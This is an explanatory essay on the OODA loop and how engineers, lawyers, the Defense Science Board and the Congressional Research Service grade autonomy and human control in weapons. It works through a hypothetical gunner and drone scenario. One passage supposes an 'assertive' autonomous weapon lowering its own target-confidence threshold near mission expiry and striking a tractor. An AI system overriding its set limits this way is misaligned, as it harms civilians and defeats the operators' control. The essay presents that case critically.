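# The OODA Loop in Autonomous Weapons, and Autonomy as a Matter of Degree

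## The decision cycle and what it means to delegate part of it

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people make decisions in a fight. John Boyd (1927–1997), the US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who devised it, used it to describe a contest in which each side repeats these stages while trying to disrupt the other's loop. Soldiers, engineers and lawyers now also use it to analyse weapons, by asking whether a person or a machine performs each stage of an attack.

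The question has no quick answer for most modern weapons, because people and machines share the work. Autonomy here means the independence that people grant a system to carry out a given task. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for the US Congress, places it on a spectrum. Other writers look for a point past which a weapon differs in kind because no person chooses what it strikes. Writers who hold either view need to describe what happens within an attack, and most of them use the OODA loop to do so.

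### Where the loop came from

The usual account of the OODA loop begins in Korea, where Boyd flew the F-86 Sabre in 1953. American reports credited the Sabre with ten victories for every loss against the Soviet-built MiG-15, although the MiG climbed and accelerated better. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* describes how Boyd attributed this record to two features of the Sabre. Its bubble canopy gave the pilot a wide view, so he saw and understood the situation sooner. Its hydraulic controls, which Boyd likened to power steering in a car, let him carry out a decision with little delay. The MiG pilot therefore kept responding to manoeuvres the Sabre had already finished, and fell further behind each time.

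Later historians put the ratio below the official ten to one, with estimates from 8.2 to 1 down to about 1.1 to 1. One estimate that Robinson cites gives 5.8 to 1 overall but only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions, which suggests that training mattered much more than canopies. Some MiGs crashed because a design fault threw them into a spin at high speed, and Sabres caught others taking off or landing, so neither kind of loss had anything to do with decision cycles. Boyd reached Korea four months before the war ended and flew 29 missions, when the Sabres had a numerical advantage and Soviet pilots had grown cautious, so his own experience gave him little cause to doubt the official ratio.

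When an army critic claimed in the early 1980s that the loop was based on the Korean War, Boyd denied it and said the idea came from flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17. Robinson's *OODA Loop or Coffee Break?* also puts the 1974 test dogfights ahead of the Korean analysis. Boyd's method for comparing aircraft by their energy had predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won easily. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) attributes the win to the YF-16's ability to change from one manoeuvre to another faster.

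Boyd called such changes "fast transients" in a briefing of August 1976. Designers had long worked on gaining energy, but *Fast transients?* (2010), a post on Slightly East of New, a blog about Boyd's ideas, points out that he also wanted a fighter that could shed it quickly. On the briefing's next chart, he generalised the idea and proposed that, to win, a force should keep a faster tempo than its adversary or work inside the adversary's time scales.

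"Patterns of Conflict", the briefing that made Boyd known, applied this idea beyond air combat. He finished a first draft in 1977, revised it for a decade and ended with nearly 200 slides on land warfare, from Sun Tzu to blitzkrieg and modern guerrillas. Robinson notes that in a 1978 version Boyd still spoke of an "observation-decision-action loop", with no separate name for orientation, the stage he later put at the centre.

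The shaky Korean evidence weakens the popular lesson that the faster side wins. It matters less when the loop serves as a vocabulary for sorting the functions in an attack, because that requires only a workable description of the stages.

### The four-step circle and Boyd's own diagram

Two American lawyers, Marra and McNeil, in *Understanding "the Loop"*, define the stages in the plain way that most writing on weapons follows:

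- **Observe:** gather data about the surroundings, through the senses or through sensors.
- **Orient:** interpret those data.
- **Decide:** weigh the possible courses of action and choose one.
- **Act:** carry out the choice.

Textbooks draw the OODA loop as a circle with four arrows. Brown and Osinga point out that Boyd never drew that circle, though he did encourage it. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports that he was still describing a straight sequence of four steps in 1989. He sketched what he meant only in 1995, for his last briefing, and that sketch looks quite different from the circle.

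Air University's *Errata* restores Boyd's drawing of the OODA loop, which a printing error had cut short. In the drawing, outside information and unfolding circumstances enter at observation. Observation feeds forward into orientation, a large box that holds five linked items: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", Boyd's phrase for taking impressions apart and recombining them. Orientation leads to decision, which Boyd subtitled "hypothesis", and then to action, subtitled "test". In this scheme, a decision is a guess about what will work, the action tests it, and feedback lines carry the result back to observation.

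Orientation is central because it governs the other three stages. Two radar operators can watch the same dot, and the one who has been told to expect an attack will see a bomber where the other sees a late airliner. They will then look for different things, consider different options and act differently. Brown and Osinga conclude that deciding quickly gains little for a side that has misread events. The importance of orientation also explains why Boyd cared so much about deception, which distorts the enemy's orientation without harming his eyesight or weapons.

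Unlike the circle, the diagram has arrows marked "implicit guidance and control". *The OODA Loop and Lean*, from Slightly East of New, describes them as running from orientation straight to observation and to action. An experienced pilot who sees an opponent's wing drop starts rolling after him before comparing any alternatives, because training has linked recognition to response without a decision in between. The arrow to observation reflects how his expectations steer where he looks next. He needs a separate decision step mainly when his experience supplies no ready answer.

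On Boyd's account, orientation settles much of the outcome before the "decide" step of the four-step loop, and a hurried human gunner, like a machine, sometimes skips that step altogether. This matters for any argument about human control, because whoever is assigned the "decide" step does not necessarily control the attack.

The British officer J. P. Storr went further and argued that OODA loops do not exist, because a real headquarters runs many decision processes at once and at several levels. Boyd partly answered this objection in "Patterns of Conflict", where he held that each level of an army has its own cycle and that the quick cycles of small units run within the slower, larger cycles of their commanders. Marra and McNeil, who favour the model, concede that its four stages overlap in time and are a gross simplification. Storr's objection still applies to anyone who refers to "the"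 loop without saying whose it is, an omission that causes real problems when the subject is weapons.

### The loop beside the targeting sequence

Armed forces have a second way to divide up an attack, which soldiers call the kill chain. In US doctrine for striking targets that appear at short notice, it has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

| Step | What it involves | Nearest stage of the loop |
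|---|---|---|
| Find | Detecting something that may be a target | Observe |
| Fix | Establishing where it is and what it is | Observe and orient |
| Track | Following it as it moves | Observe, continuously |
| Target | Choosing a weapon, checking the rules and the risk to bystanders, getting approval | Orient and decide |
| Engage | Using force | Act |
| Assess | Judging the effect and whether to strike again | Observe and orient, on the next turn |

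The OODA loop and the kill chain match only loosely. The kill chain has no single step for orientation. Identifying the object is part of "fix", while judging whether an attack would be lawful and worthwhile is part of "target". A weapon could therefore automate the identification and leave the judgement to a person, but the word "orient" doesn't distinguish between the two. The steps of the kill chain can also overlap, since tracking continues while other people choose the weapon and seek approval.

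The sequence also differs from Boyd's loop in following a target through an organisation, where one team may find it, another approve the strike and a third fire. Boyd's loop follows an actor, originally a single pilot, who faces an opponent with a loop of his own. The six steps leave out that opponent's thinking and the implicit path from recognition to action. Doctrine puts approval between identifying a target and striking it, but a weapon that fires on recognition either skips approval or relies on approval given earlier.

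### One engagement, handed over stage by stage

Suppose an officer has orders to keep enemy rocket launchers away from a bridge. He posts a gunner on a hill above the only road and gives her an old type of missile that she must steer by joystick all the way to the target.

At first she does every step herself. She sees a tracked vehicle leave a line of trees, with a farm truck close behind it (observe). The load on its back looks like a launcher. Her own army's engineers use the same chassis, but a radio message an hour ago reported that they had pulled back, so she takes the vehicle for an enemy launcher heading for the bridge (orient). She could fire now, call the officer, or wait for the truck to turn off, and she chooses to wait (decide). Then she fires and steers the missile in (act). The vehicle stops and burns, and she looks to see whether anyone is following it, which starts the next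 cycle.

**Action** is the easiest stage to hand over. With a newer missile, she marks the vehicle on a screen, and a seeker in the nose steers the missile toward it. This is delegation, in which a person hands a function to a machine within stated limits of target, place, time and permitted action. The limits here are very tight, because the missile may fly only at the vehicle she marked and for less than a minute. She is still *in the loop*, because she selects the target.

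Next the officer replaces her own view of the road with a drone whose software alerts her when something moves. Marra and McNeil show what delegating **observation** requires by comparing a man and a robot who each meet a boulder on a path. The man takes in its size, its weight and the open ground beside it almost without noticing. The robot's builders have to engineer each of those perceptions, and if the sensors miss something, every later step can go wrong. The officer now depends on similar engineering, so if the software flags the tracked vehicle but not the truck, she may never learn the truck was there.

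When software takes over **orientation**, it labels the vehicle "rocket launcher" and attaches a confidence score. It does this by comparing the image with the pictures it was trained on, which take the place of what Boyd called previous experiences. It can't use the radio message about the engineers unless somebody has built a way to feed it in. The gunner still presses the button and still counts as in the loop, but the label has answered most of the questions she used to work out for herself. Unless she has the time and the means to check it, her decision comes down to whether she trusts the software.

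The officer then delegates the remaining step, the **decision**, by writing a rule: strike any vehicle labelled "rocket launcher" on this four-kilometre stretch before dusk, provided no other vehicle is within fifty metres. The system can now *select and engage* a target, which means picking it out and using force against it. Most definitions of autonomous weapons are based on these two functions. The American definition, for example, covers weapons that can perform both after activation without further intervention by an operator.

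The officer can still keep the gunner involved. If the system shows her its choice and fires after twenty seconds unless she presses a stop button, she is *on the loop*, meaning she watches and can halt the weapon. In a 2009 plan quoted by Marra and McNeil, the US Air Force expected people to move increasingly into this monitoring role. To use her veto well, the gunner has to observe and orient for herself within the twenty seconds, finding the truck in the picture and remembering the radio message. If she only has time to read the label, her supervision is nominal.

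If the officer removes the stop button, or the radio link fails and the system keeps operating, she is *out of the loop*, meaning that no person intervenes after activation. The software's path from recognition to firing now resembles the pilot's implicit guidance, but the software can't stop itself when something looks wrong, as a pilot can, unless people wrote in an exception for that case.

"Out of the loop", however, refers to the fast loop on the road. Earlier that day the officer went through a slower one. He studied reports, judged what was likely to come down the road, and set the type of vehicle to target, the stretch of road and the hours. The software then chose the individual vehicle. But the officer could not orient himself to events that had not yet happened. The rule stays in force until dusk, so if the engineers come back at four o'clock with a crane on that same chassis,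 the software may well label it a launcher and attack, which it could not do if the rule expired at three.

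## Scales that grade each stage of the loop

At the bridge, the gunner and the software shared the work in several ways before the officer took her out of the loop. Engineers assign each such arrangement a level of automation, which is a number on a scale that runs from a human performing the whole function to a machine performing all of it. The best-known scale dates from 1978 and was not developed for weapons.

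### One ladder, then four

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors, when they search the seabed or recover objects. Nobody could yet build a robot to do such work alone, so designers had to settle how much help a computer should give the person at the controls. The two engineers set out the possibilities as ten levels. In the later wording that Marra and McNeil reprint, they run roughly as follows:

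| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person only on request |
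| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person only when its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without reference to the person |

If the software proposes a vehicle and waits for the gunner's approval, her weapon is at Level 5. If it fires unless she presses a stop button within twenty seconds, it is at Level 6. For weapons this is the largest step on the scale, because a Level 6 weapon shoots even if the gunner faints or the enemy jams the radio, while a Level 5 weapon holds its fire.

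The higher steps matter much less. Marra and McNeil write that Levels 6 to 9 leave the person varying degrees of approval or veto, but on the scale's own wording only Level 6 includes a veto. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person learns afterwards. These distinctions made sense on the seabed, where an operator who learned that a mechanical arm had picked up the wrong object could make it put the object back. Learning that a missile has struck the wrong vehicle does not let a gunner undo the strike.

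The ladder also begins only once there are options to list, so it leaves out the software that found the vehicle and labelled it a rocket launcher. Two weapons could both be at Level 5 even if one gunner watches the road herself and the other sees only a label.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by grading four functions separately. Each can run from low to high:

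- **Information acquisition.** At a low level, a motor sweeps a sensor across the scene. At a middle level the system highlights some of what the sensor picks up, and at a high level it filters, so the operator sees only what passes the filter.
- **Information analysis.** At a low level, the system projects a track forward to show where an object is heading. At a higher level it combines several measurements into one judgement, such as a label.
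- **Decision selection.** The ten-level ladder applies here most directly, from a full list of options to a choice made without the person.
- **Action implementation.** The grade depends on how much of the carrying-out the machine does in place of a person's hand or voice.

Marra and McNeil point out that these functions correspond closely to observe, orient, decide and act. Grading each function separately shows differences that the single scale does not. For example, software that highlights the tracked vehicle leaves the farm truck on the gunner's screen, while software that filters may remove it.

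Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A gunner who works from software's labels checks them instead of searching the road. Checking calls for different training, and it is easy to do badly when the software is usually right.

### Versions for aircraft and spacecraft

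Bruce Clough worked on drones at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Clough (2002) described a progression in which the person starts as the pilot, becomes the operator, then the supervisor, and finally just the customer. The laboratory needed a way to measure how far a drone had moved along this progression. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* quotes the laboratory's 2002 team as reasoning that, since its algorithms were to replace a pilot's decisions, it could borrow measures from specialists in human performance. The team settled on the OODA loop as the obvious choice for an air force.

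The resulting scale, known as the Autonomous Control Levels, runs from 0 to 10 and has a column for each stage of the loop. Marra and McNeil reproduce three rows, which they take from a later conference paper by the engineer Eric Sholes. In shortened form:

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, remotely piloted vehicle | Flight sensors and a camera on board | Data go to the remote pilot, whose commands come back | Nothing on board | The remote pilot controls the aircraft |
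| 5, real-time coordination of several vehicles | Own sensors detect targets; the system combines them with outside data | The group diagnoses faults and manages its resources | Plans its own path for present and predicted conditions; avoids collisions | The group carries out a tactical plan that people assign |
| 10, fully autonomous | Aware of everything in the battlespace | Coordinates as necessary | Capable of total independence | Needs little guidance of any kind |

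The levels between these rows include a vehicle whose mission people can change in flight (Level 2), one that adapts to faults and unexpected events (Level 4), and a swarm with a shared picture of the battle (Level 9). AFRL designed the scale partly for cases where one operator controls many vehicles, which is why so much of its upper half concerns coordination.

Sheridan and Verplank's ladder grades authority, meaning who has to agree before something happens, while AFRL's Autonomous Control Levels mainly grade ability. Marra and McNeil put the armed ground robot SWORDS, which can carry a machine gun, at Level 0 or 1, because a soldier loads, aims and fires it. They put the Global Hawk, an unarmed spy plane that can take off and land almost unaided, at Level 1 or 2. That ranking is sensible as a measure of engineering, but a high level is a poor indicator that a machine can kill without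 a person's approval. A fleet of unarmed weather drones that coordinated their flights would rank higher than the Global Hawk, and a lone missile that chose its own target could rank below the drones.

Ryan Proud, Jeremy Hart and Richard Mrozinski of the US space agency NASA published a scale in 2003 that comes closer to what a student of weapons needs. They were planning a crewed spacecraft and wanted to set the right level for each of its functions separately. Their scale also uses the four stages of the OODA loop, with eight levels in each, and grades both who does the work and what the crew gets to see. Half of the levels, in paraphrase, are:

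| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person gathers and monitors all data | The person analyses and interprets everything | The person ranks the options alone | Only the person can execute |
| 3 | The computer displays all data, unsorted | The computer does most of the analysis; the person interprets | Both rank the options; the person's ranking prevails | The computer executes after the person approves |
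| 6 | The computer filters and ranks the data it displays | The computer interprets the data and displays all its results | The computer ranks the options and displays a shortlist with reasons | The computer executes and informs the person, who can override it afterwards |
| 8 | The computer gathers and filters data but displays none | The computer interprets the data but displays no result | The computer makes the final ranking and displays nothing | The computer executes; the person cannot intervene |

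The sixth level of the last column reflects the scale's origins in spaceflight, because it lets a human override an action after the computer has carried it out. A spacecraft's crew can often undo what a computer has done, by closing a valve again or switching back to a spare pump, but no one can undo the detonation of a warhead.

### One weapon, four numbers

We can use the NASA scale to score the gunner's weapon at each stage. Suppose the software filters and ranks the drone's pictures before she sees them, which scores 6 for observing. It also scores 6 for orienting, because it labels each vehicle and shows her the label with its confidence score, and 6 for deciding, because it offers her a shortlist of targets with the reasons for each. It scores 3 for acting, because it fires only after she approves.

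The weapon could be changed in either of two ways. In one version, the officer keeps the same display, but the weapon can fire without her approval. In the other, she must still approve every strike, but she no longer sees the drone's pictures or the labels. The screen shows her one proposed target without any reasons, which would rate a 7 for deciding on NASA's scale.

| Arrangement | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act | Average |
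|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full display, gunner must approve | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.25 |
| Full display, weapon fires without her | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.5 |
| One proposal without reasons, gunner must approve | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |

The two altered weapons have the same average, 6.5, but different faults. With one, the gunner can't stop the missile even if she sees that the software has mistaken an engineers' crane for a launcher. With the other, she can stop the missile, but nothing on her screen would show her the mistake. An officer couldn't tell from the average whether to restore her authority to stop the missile or her view of the road.

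Averaging is also misleading because the levels are ranks, and the gaps between them are not equal. On the NASA scale, replacing the gunner's approval with a timed veto moves the action score from 3 to 4, which raises the average by 0.25. Replacing the drone's unsorted video, scored 3, with a ranked display, scored 6, raises it by 0.75. By this measure, the better display adds three times as much autonomy as removing the requirement for the gunner's approval.

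Four separate scores are much better than one, but they leave out the limits on the delegation. The officer's rule scores the same whether it expires at three o'clock or at dusk, and whether it covers four kilometres of road or forty. Those limits determined whether the engineers' crane was in danger. The Congressional Research Service treats such limits as a separate factor in its continuum.

### Automation, autonomy and the boulder

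In a 2013 law review article, Marra and McNeil used the engineers' scales in a legal argument. They asked when a drone stops being automated and becomes autonomous, because they expected the law to have more trouble with autonomous machines. Engineers often distinguish the two by whether the machine departs from a preset plan. An autopilot is automatic because it executes a plan exactly as programmed, while an autonomous guidance system can choose actions for itself.

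The article starts from a similar contrast between automation, which replaces routine manual steps with a fixed sequence, and autonomy, which is meant to imitate how a person would do the task. One definition that Marra and McNeil cite also requires choice and the deliberate pursuit of goals. They add that a truly autonomous machine may also learn from experience. Taken strictly, this standard would exclude nearly every weapon, and they don't hold to it. They conclude that no clear line separates automation from autonomy and that a machine has more or less of each.

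The example of the man and the robot that meet a boulder on a path shows why. After observing the boulder, the robot still has to orient itself, and if it processes its sensor data too slowly, it may hit the boulder first. Its builders can keep the decision very simple by having it stop and call for help, or they can give it a manoeuvre: turn left ninety degrees, advance five feet, turn right, and repeat if the way is still blocked. A more capable robot might weigh several routes for safety and speed. Each design is a little more independent than the one before, and it is hard to say which one is the first to count as autonomous.

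Marra and McNeil use three measures of autonomy. *Frequency of operator interaction* is how often the machine needs a person. One robot stops without a steady stream of commands, a second needs permission only when it meets an obstacle, and a third needs nothing after someone presses "go". *Tolerance for environmental uncertainty* is how well the machine copes with conditions its builders did not foresee, such as a rock of an unfamiliar size. *Level of assertiveness* is how far the machine may change its plan on its own to complete its mission.

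They illustrate assertiveness with a robot that normally considers only actions with at least a 90 per cent chance of success. Its only way forward is a jump with an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of damaging itself or its surroundings. An unassertive robot stops or calls for help. An assertive one lowers its threshold for this decision and jumps. The same freedom would be alarming in a weapon. If its software had found no launcher by late afternoon and its mission was about to expire, it could lower the confidence it required to label an object a launcher, and so target a tractor.

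Marra and McNeil use these measures to place machines on a spectrum from automated to autonomous. A welding robot in a car factory is near the automated end, and a future drone that could seek, identify and kill an enemy without human interaction is near the autonomous end. They also apply the measures to the Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1991 Gulf War. It needed almost nothing from its operator after launch, but people had to set its target beforehand. It could fly only over ground they had already mapped, and it could not respond to changes. It was independent but neither adaptable nor assertive, and Marra and McNeil class it as automated.

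The Tomahawk shows both the value of the three measures and a weakness in them. Marra and McNeil give no rule for combining them, so anyone who wants a single position on the spectrum faces the averaging problem again. A buried landmine, for example, can wait for years without an operator, but it does not adapt and has no plan to change, so it ranks with the welding robot on two of the three measures. Yet nobody chooses the person who steps on it, and writers who look for a dividing line between weapons care most about that, so for them even a simple weapon can raise the problem of control.

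The spectrum does capture how much people can adjust a machine's autonomy. Marra and McNeil stress that engineers control which functions a machine performs alone and when it may do so. For example, a drone can choose its own flight path while a person decides whether to fire. The Predator and Reaper at the time had three flight modes, from remote control to pre-programmed flight, and the operator switched between them. Marra and McNeil rated most of the American drone fleet at Level 0, 1 or 2 on AFRL's scale, and named a few air defences as exceptions because they could fire by themselves.

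### Rules for one stage at a time

Because the level of autonomy can differ by stage, Marra and McNeil propose that the law should differ by stage too. In a shorter version of their argument, which the Brookings Institution published in August 2012, they give the example of a police drone over a busy road. They argue that describing a person as "in" or "out" of the loop is too simple, because a machine goes through hundreds or thousands of loops in one mission. One loop may end in a small change of course and another in stopping a driver. A lawmaker could let the machine change course on its own but require a person's permission to stop the car.

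Rules could also apply to a single stage. A legislature worried about privacy might restrict observation by limiting where the drone may look and for how long. One worried about accuracy might require more observation before a risky act. If accountability mattered most, the legislature could require a person's signature for each use of force, or let the machine decide and hold a named person responsible for its errors.

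For acts that need human involvement, the law would have to choose between approval in advance and a veto. Marra and McNeil treat this as a real difference and cite legal research on default rules, which suggests that the choice of default can change the outcome. On the older scale, approval in advance is Level 5 and a veto is Level 6. Officials who write "a human must be able to stop the attack" have accepted Level 6, perhaps without realizing it.

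The proposal works best where the stages are easy to separate, as when a camera films for ten minutes and a person then decides. It works less well when one piece of software both labels an object and triggers the response. Because orientation settles so much before anyone decides, lawmakers would have to regulate it as well as the "decide" stage, for example by requiring that the gunner see the picture behind the label and have time to examine it.

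### Whose loop is it?

Marra and McNeil say that people who argue about humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop are talking about Boyd's OODA loop. They have some evidence for this. In the 2009 plan they cite, the Air Force expected people to move "on" the loop and drones to compress the OODA loop. However, errors in their account of Boyd reduce confidence in it. The article has American F-18s fighting "MiG-5" jets over Korea, although the F-18 first flew in 1978, and the shorter version replaces the F-18 with the F-80.

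The phrase has an older source in control engineering, where a closed loop is a circuit in which a controller compares the actual state of something with the desired state, makes a correction, and measures the result. A helmsman does this when he checks the compass, turns the wheel and watches the bow come round. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. In the middle phase, from about 1955 to 1970, engineers adapted their models to describe the whole closed loop of communication, decision and control, with the human operator inside it. They were therefore putting people in loops well before Boyd gave his "fast transients" briefing in August 1976.

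It seems likely, then, that the military phrase came from engineering and that writers on drones later attached it to Boyd. Mixing the two loops causes confusion because a person can be in one but not the other when using the same weapon. When the gunner steered her old missile by joystick, she was in both loops. With the newer missile, an engineer would say she has left the guidance loop, since the seeker now corrects the missile's path. A policy official would say she is still in the loop, since she selected the target. Both are right, and they couldn't resolve a disagreement until they said which loop they meant.

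### The case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) called for more autonomy but sharply criticized the scales. The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense. The task force's co-chairs say they reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them of little help to designers. They call such studies counter-productive because the studies direct attention to the computer, when designers should be working out how it and its operator will achieve something together.

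The co-chairs also object that a numbered scale implies that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that engineers can build a class of vehicles to operate at one level for a whole mission. An ordinary drone flight has no single level, because the drone may take off by itself, follow a series of waypoints, have its camera controlled by an analyst over the target area, and fly home alone if the radio link fails. The Board counted several of these functions, including automatic take-off and automatic return to base, among the proven ones that the armed forces used too little.

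The Board recommended replacing levels with a three-part framework. Designers would ask which mental tasks fall to people and which to computers at each *echelon*, from the person handling one vehicle to the commander of a larger force. They would follow the *mission timeline*, because the division of work may change from one phase to the next, and set out the *trade-offs* of each choice. Three years later, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing from the Pentagon's autonomy research community, repeated the framework and the Board's definition of autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing".

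That definition treats autonomy as a property of an action and removes most of the distinction between automation and autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) explained the Board's meaning as the automation of a particular function within programmed limits. A Tomahawk missile's navigation would meet that definition, but not the one in *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank. The briefing requires a system to direct itself "in an adaptive manner" and takes this to imply some machine learning. Two officers could therefore read the same specification for an "autonomous" aircraft and expect very different machines.

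The Mitchell Institute defends scales because of that danger. Its researcher Heather Penney argued that disagreement over the word "autonomy" put the Air Force's new unmanned aircraft at risk, because the officers who write requirements and the engineers who meet them could work at cross-purposes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported before the institute published its framework. The Pentagon's categories of drones left out autonomous capability, and an earlier set of autonomy levels from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, did not deal specifically with aircraft. The Mitchell Institute wanted a framework that joined the two. The framework also separates the core functions that keep an aircraft flying without direct human control from the functions that serve its mission.

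That separation reflects part of the Board's criticism, as did some earlier engineering work. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a test station for operators of several drones, with a separate set of levels for each of four tasks: allocating work, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. The levels were adaptive, so the division of work could change. An operator might leave route planning to the computer and keep control of the weapons. The Board's objection to one fixed level for a whole mission applies fully to a statement such as "this drone is Level 5", but hardly applies to a design like ALOA or to the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues.

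The complaint about neglected teamwork is harder to answer. A score of 6 for orienting means that the computer displays its interpretation, but the display is useful only if the gunner can understand it under fire. Evidence from other industries supports the complaint. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises a journal issue that opens with the engineer David Kaber's critical review of the scales. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning report that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes, such models had been of little use in predicting how people performed. Gunners have far less time than control-room operators, so the findings may not apply directly to weapons, but they are a reason not to assume that the operator of a weapon with a lower score will catch more mistakes.

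The Board has the stronger argument about design, but the Mitchell Institute has a fair point about contracts. A buyer needs a short way to tell a manufacturer what to build, and "Level 3 for weapon release, Level 6 for route planning" does that reasonably well if both sides use the same written scale. A description of human control over an attack must also include the target, the area, the time limit and what the operator can see.

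### Which scales people still use

Sheridan and Verplank's ladder has lasted longest. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected, and researchers still cite, criticise and adapt them. They usually refine the levels with the four functions of 2000. Clough's levels and NASA's eight-level scale now appear mainly in technical work on drones and spacecraft. In 2025 and 2026, the numbered scale most widely used in everyday life was SAE International's scale for cars, which runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). It has the old fault of giving one number to a whole system, but partly makes up for this by requiring a statement of the roads and conditions in which the number applies.

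Military writers also still grade autonomy by degree. In 2026, for example, the National Defense University published a table of this kind that is relevant to targeting software. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons has no numbered levels. It classifies weapons by what an operator has selected and whether the operator can intervene, so a contractor's report that a missile has reached "Level 4" isn't enough to determine which Pentagon rules apply.

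## How the Congressional Research Service defines autonomy

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is a nonpartisan agency within the Library of Congress that advises members and committees of Congress. It explains autonomy to the members, most of whom are not engineers, who decide which weapons to fund and which to restrict. Between 2016 and 2026, CRS described autonomy in at least three ways, and the same weapon can fall into different classes depending on the description used.

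### What a CRS report can establish

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) works only at the direction of Congress. Its reports carry a disclaimer that readers should rely on them only for public understanding of what CRS has told members of Congress. The reports are good evidence of what a published policy contains and of how officials and scholars use a word. They do not make law or bind the Pentagon, so an officer can reject CRS's idea of autonomy as a spectrum without breaking a rule.

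The Congressional Research Service's reports also depend on public information. In January 2025, its *Defense Primer* (2025), a short briefing on American policy, said the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons. The next edition, *Defense Primer* (2026), dropped that wording in March 2026 and said that senior defence officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing or had developed such weapons. The change might reflect a new weapon, a more cautious author or a routine edit, and an outside reader cannot tell which.

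The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has no single official definition of autonomy either, because its authors write for different purposes. The 2016 account comes from a report on lethal weapons by Thomas B. Payne, an Air Force officer on a fellowship at CRS. The report behind the 2018 account covers ground-force robots, most of which are unarmed. CRS once listed the 2016 report as further reading in its primer, but the 2026 edition omits it.

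### Two factors in place of one label

The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) starts from the confusion among existing definitions and lists seven of them in an appendix. The ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen include "any unsupervised activity" by a robot, which would cover a machine sweeping an empty hangar. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, counts only weapons that identify and fire on targets "without meaningful human intervention". The International Committee of the Red Cross's definition covers weapons that can acquire, track, select and attack targets independently. CRS finds that engineers' definitions tend to be more exact but less useful for public debate about risk, law and ethics.

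CRS combines the definitions into a continuum based mainly on two factors. The first is *target specificity*, or how narrowly people define the target when they activate the weapon. They can define it by place, time and description. The officer at the bridge used all three when he limited the software to a four-kilometre stretch of road, to the hours before dusk and to vehicles it labelled "rocket launcher".

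The second factor is *execution flexibility*, the range of actions a system may start by itself to pursue its assigned goal. The officer's weapon had little flexibility because it could only watch the road, fire or hold its fire. If he had also let it send the drone behind the hill, follow a launcher off the road and choose between two kinds of missile, its flexibility would have grown while the definition of the target stayed the same.

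Autonomy rises as execution flexibility grows and as target specificity falls. CRS uses the phrase "broad targeting specificity" for targets that people have specified only loosely, which can be confusing. In this section, *high* specificity means a narrowly defined target.

Unlike the engineers' scales, the continuum accounts for the limits on a delegation. A later expiry time makes the weapon more autonomous because the person who set the limit has to foresee more. In the OODA loop, a narrow target definition settles much of the machine's orienting and deciding in advance. Execution flexibility determines how freely the machine can observe and act.

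CRS uses the two factors to explain what other writers mean by autonomy. It suggests that people call a system autonomous when they worry about where the decision is made and how predictable the system is, and that loosely defined targets and a wide choice of actions both cause this worry. CRS adds that what they worry about may be real or only perceived. The continuum therefore summarizes informed intuitions, and CRS gives no units for measuring either factor.

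### Why a weapon occupies a range

The officer could use the same missile in two ways on the same day. In the morning, the gunner marks one vehicle and fires at it. In the afternoon, he activates his rule and the software chooses the target. CRS describes such a weapon as occupying "a range rather than a point" on the continuum, because both factors may vary with the conflict, the mission or even a single objective. The weapon has a specific degree of autonomy only when someone activates it with that day's limits.

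CRS reported in 2016 that South Korea's gun towers on the border with the North could fire by themselves, but that their assignment required a human to consent first. The towers would therefore be much farther along the continuum if judged by their equipment than if judged by their orders.

CRS warns that people who discuss a weapon's autonomy often describe its most autonomous setting. This may lead lawmakers to judge each device as a whole instead of defining acceptable conditions of use for any device. CRS compares this to regulating bombs by "expected collateral casualties", which depend on where a bomb is used. The same bomb may be used lawfully against an isolated bunker or to commit a war crime in a market.

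The time limit matters especially because military judgements go out of date. CRS reports a dispute over whether a commander can decide in advance how much harm to civilians an attack would justify. Critics say the answer depends on the circumstances at the time, so nobody can program it beforehand. Their opponents would limit how long the weapon may operate, so that it stops before the judgement goes out of date.

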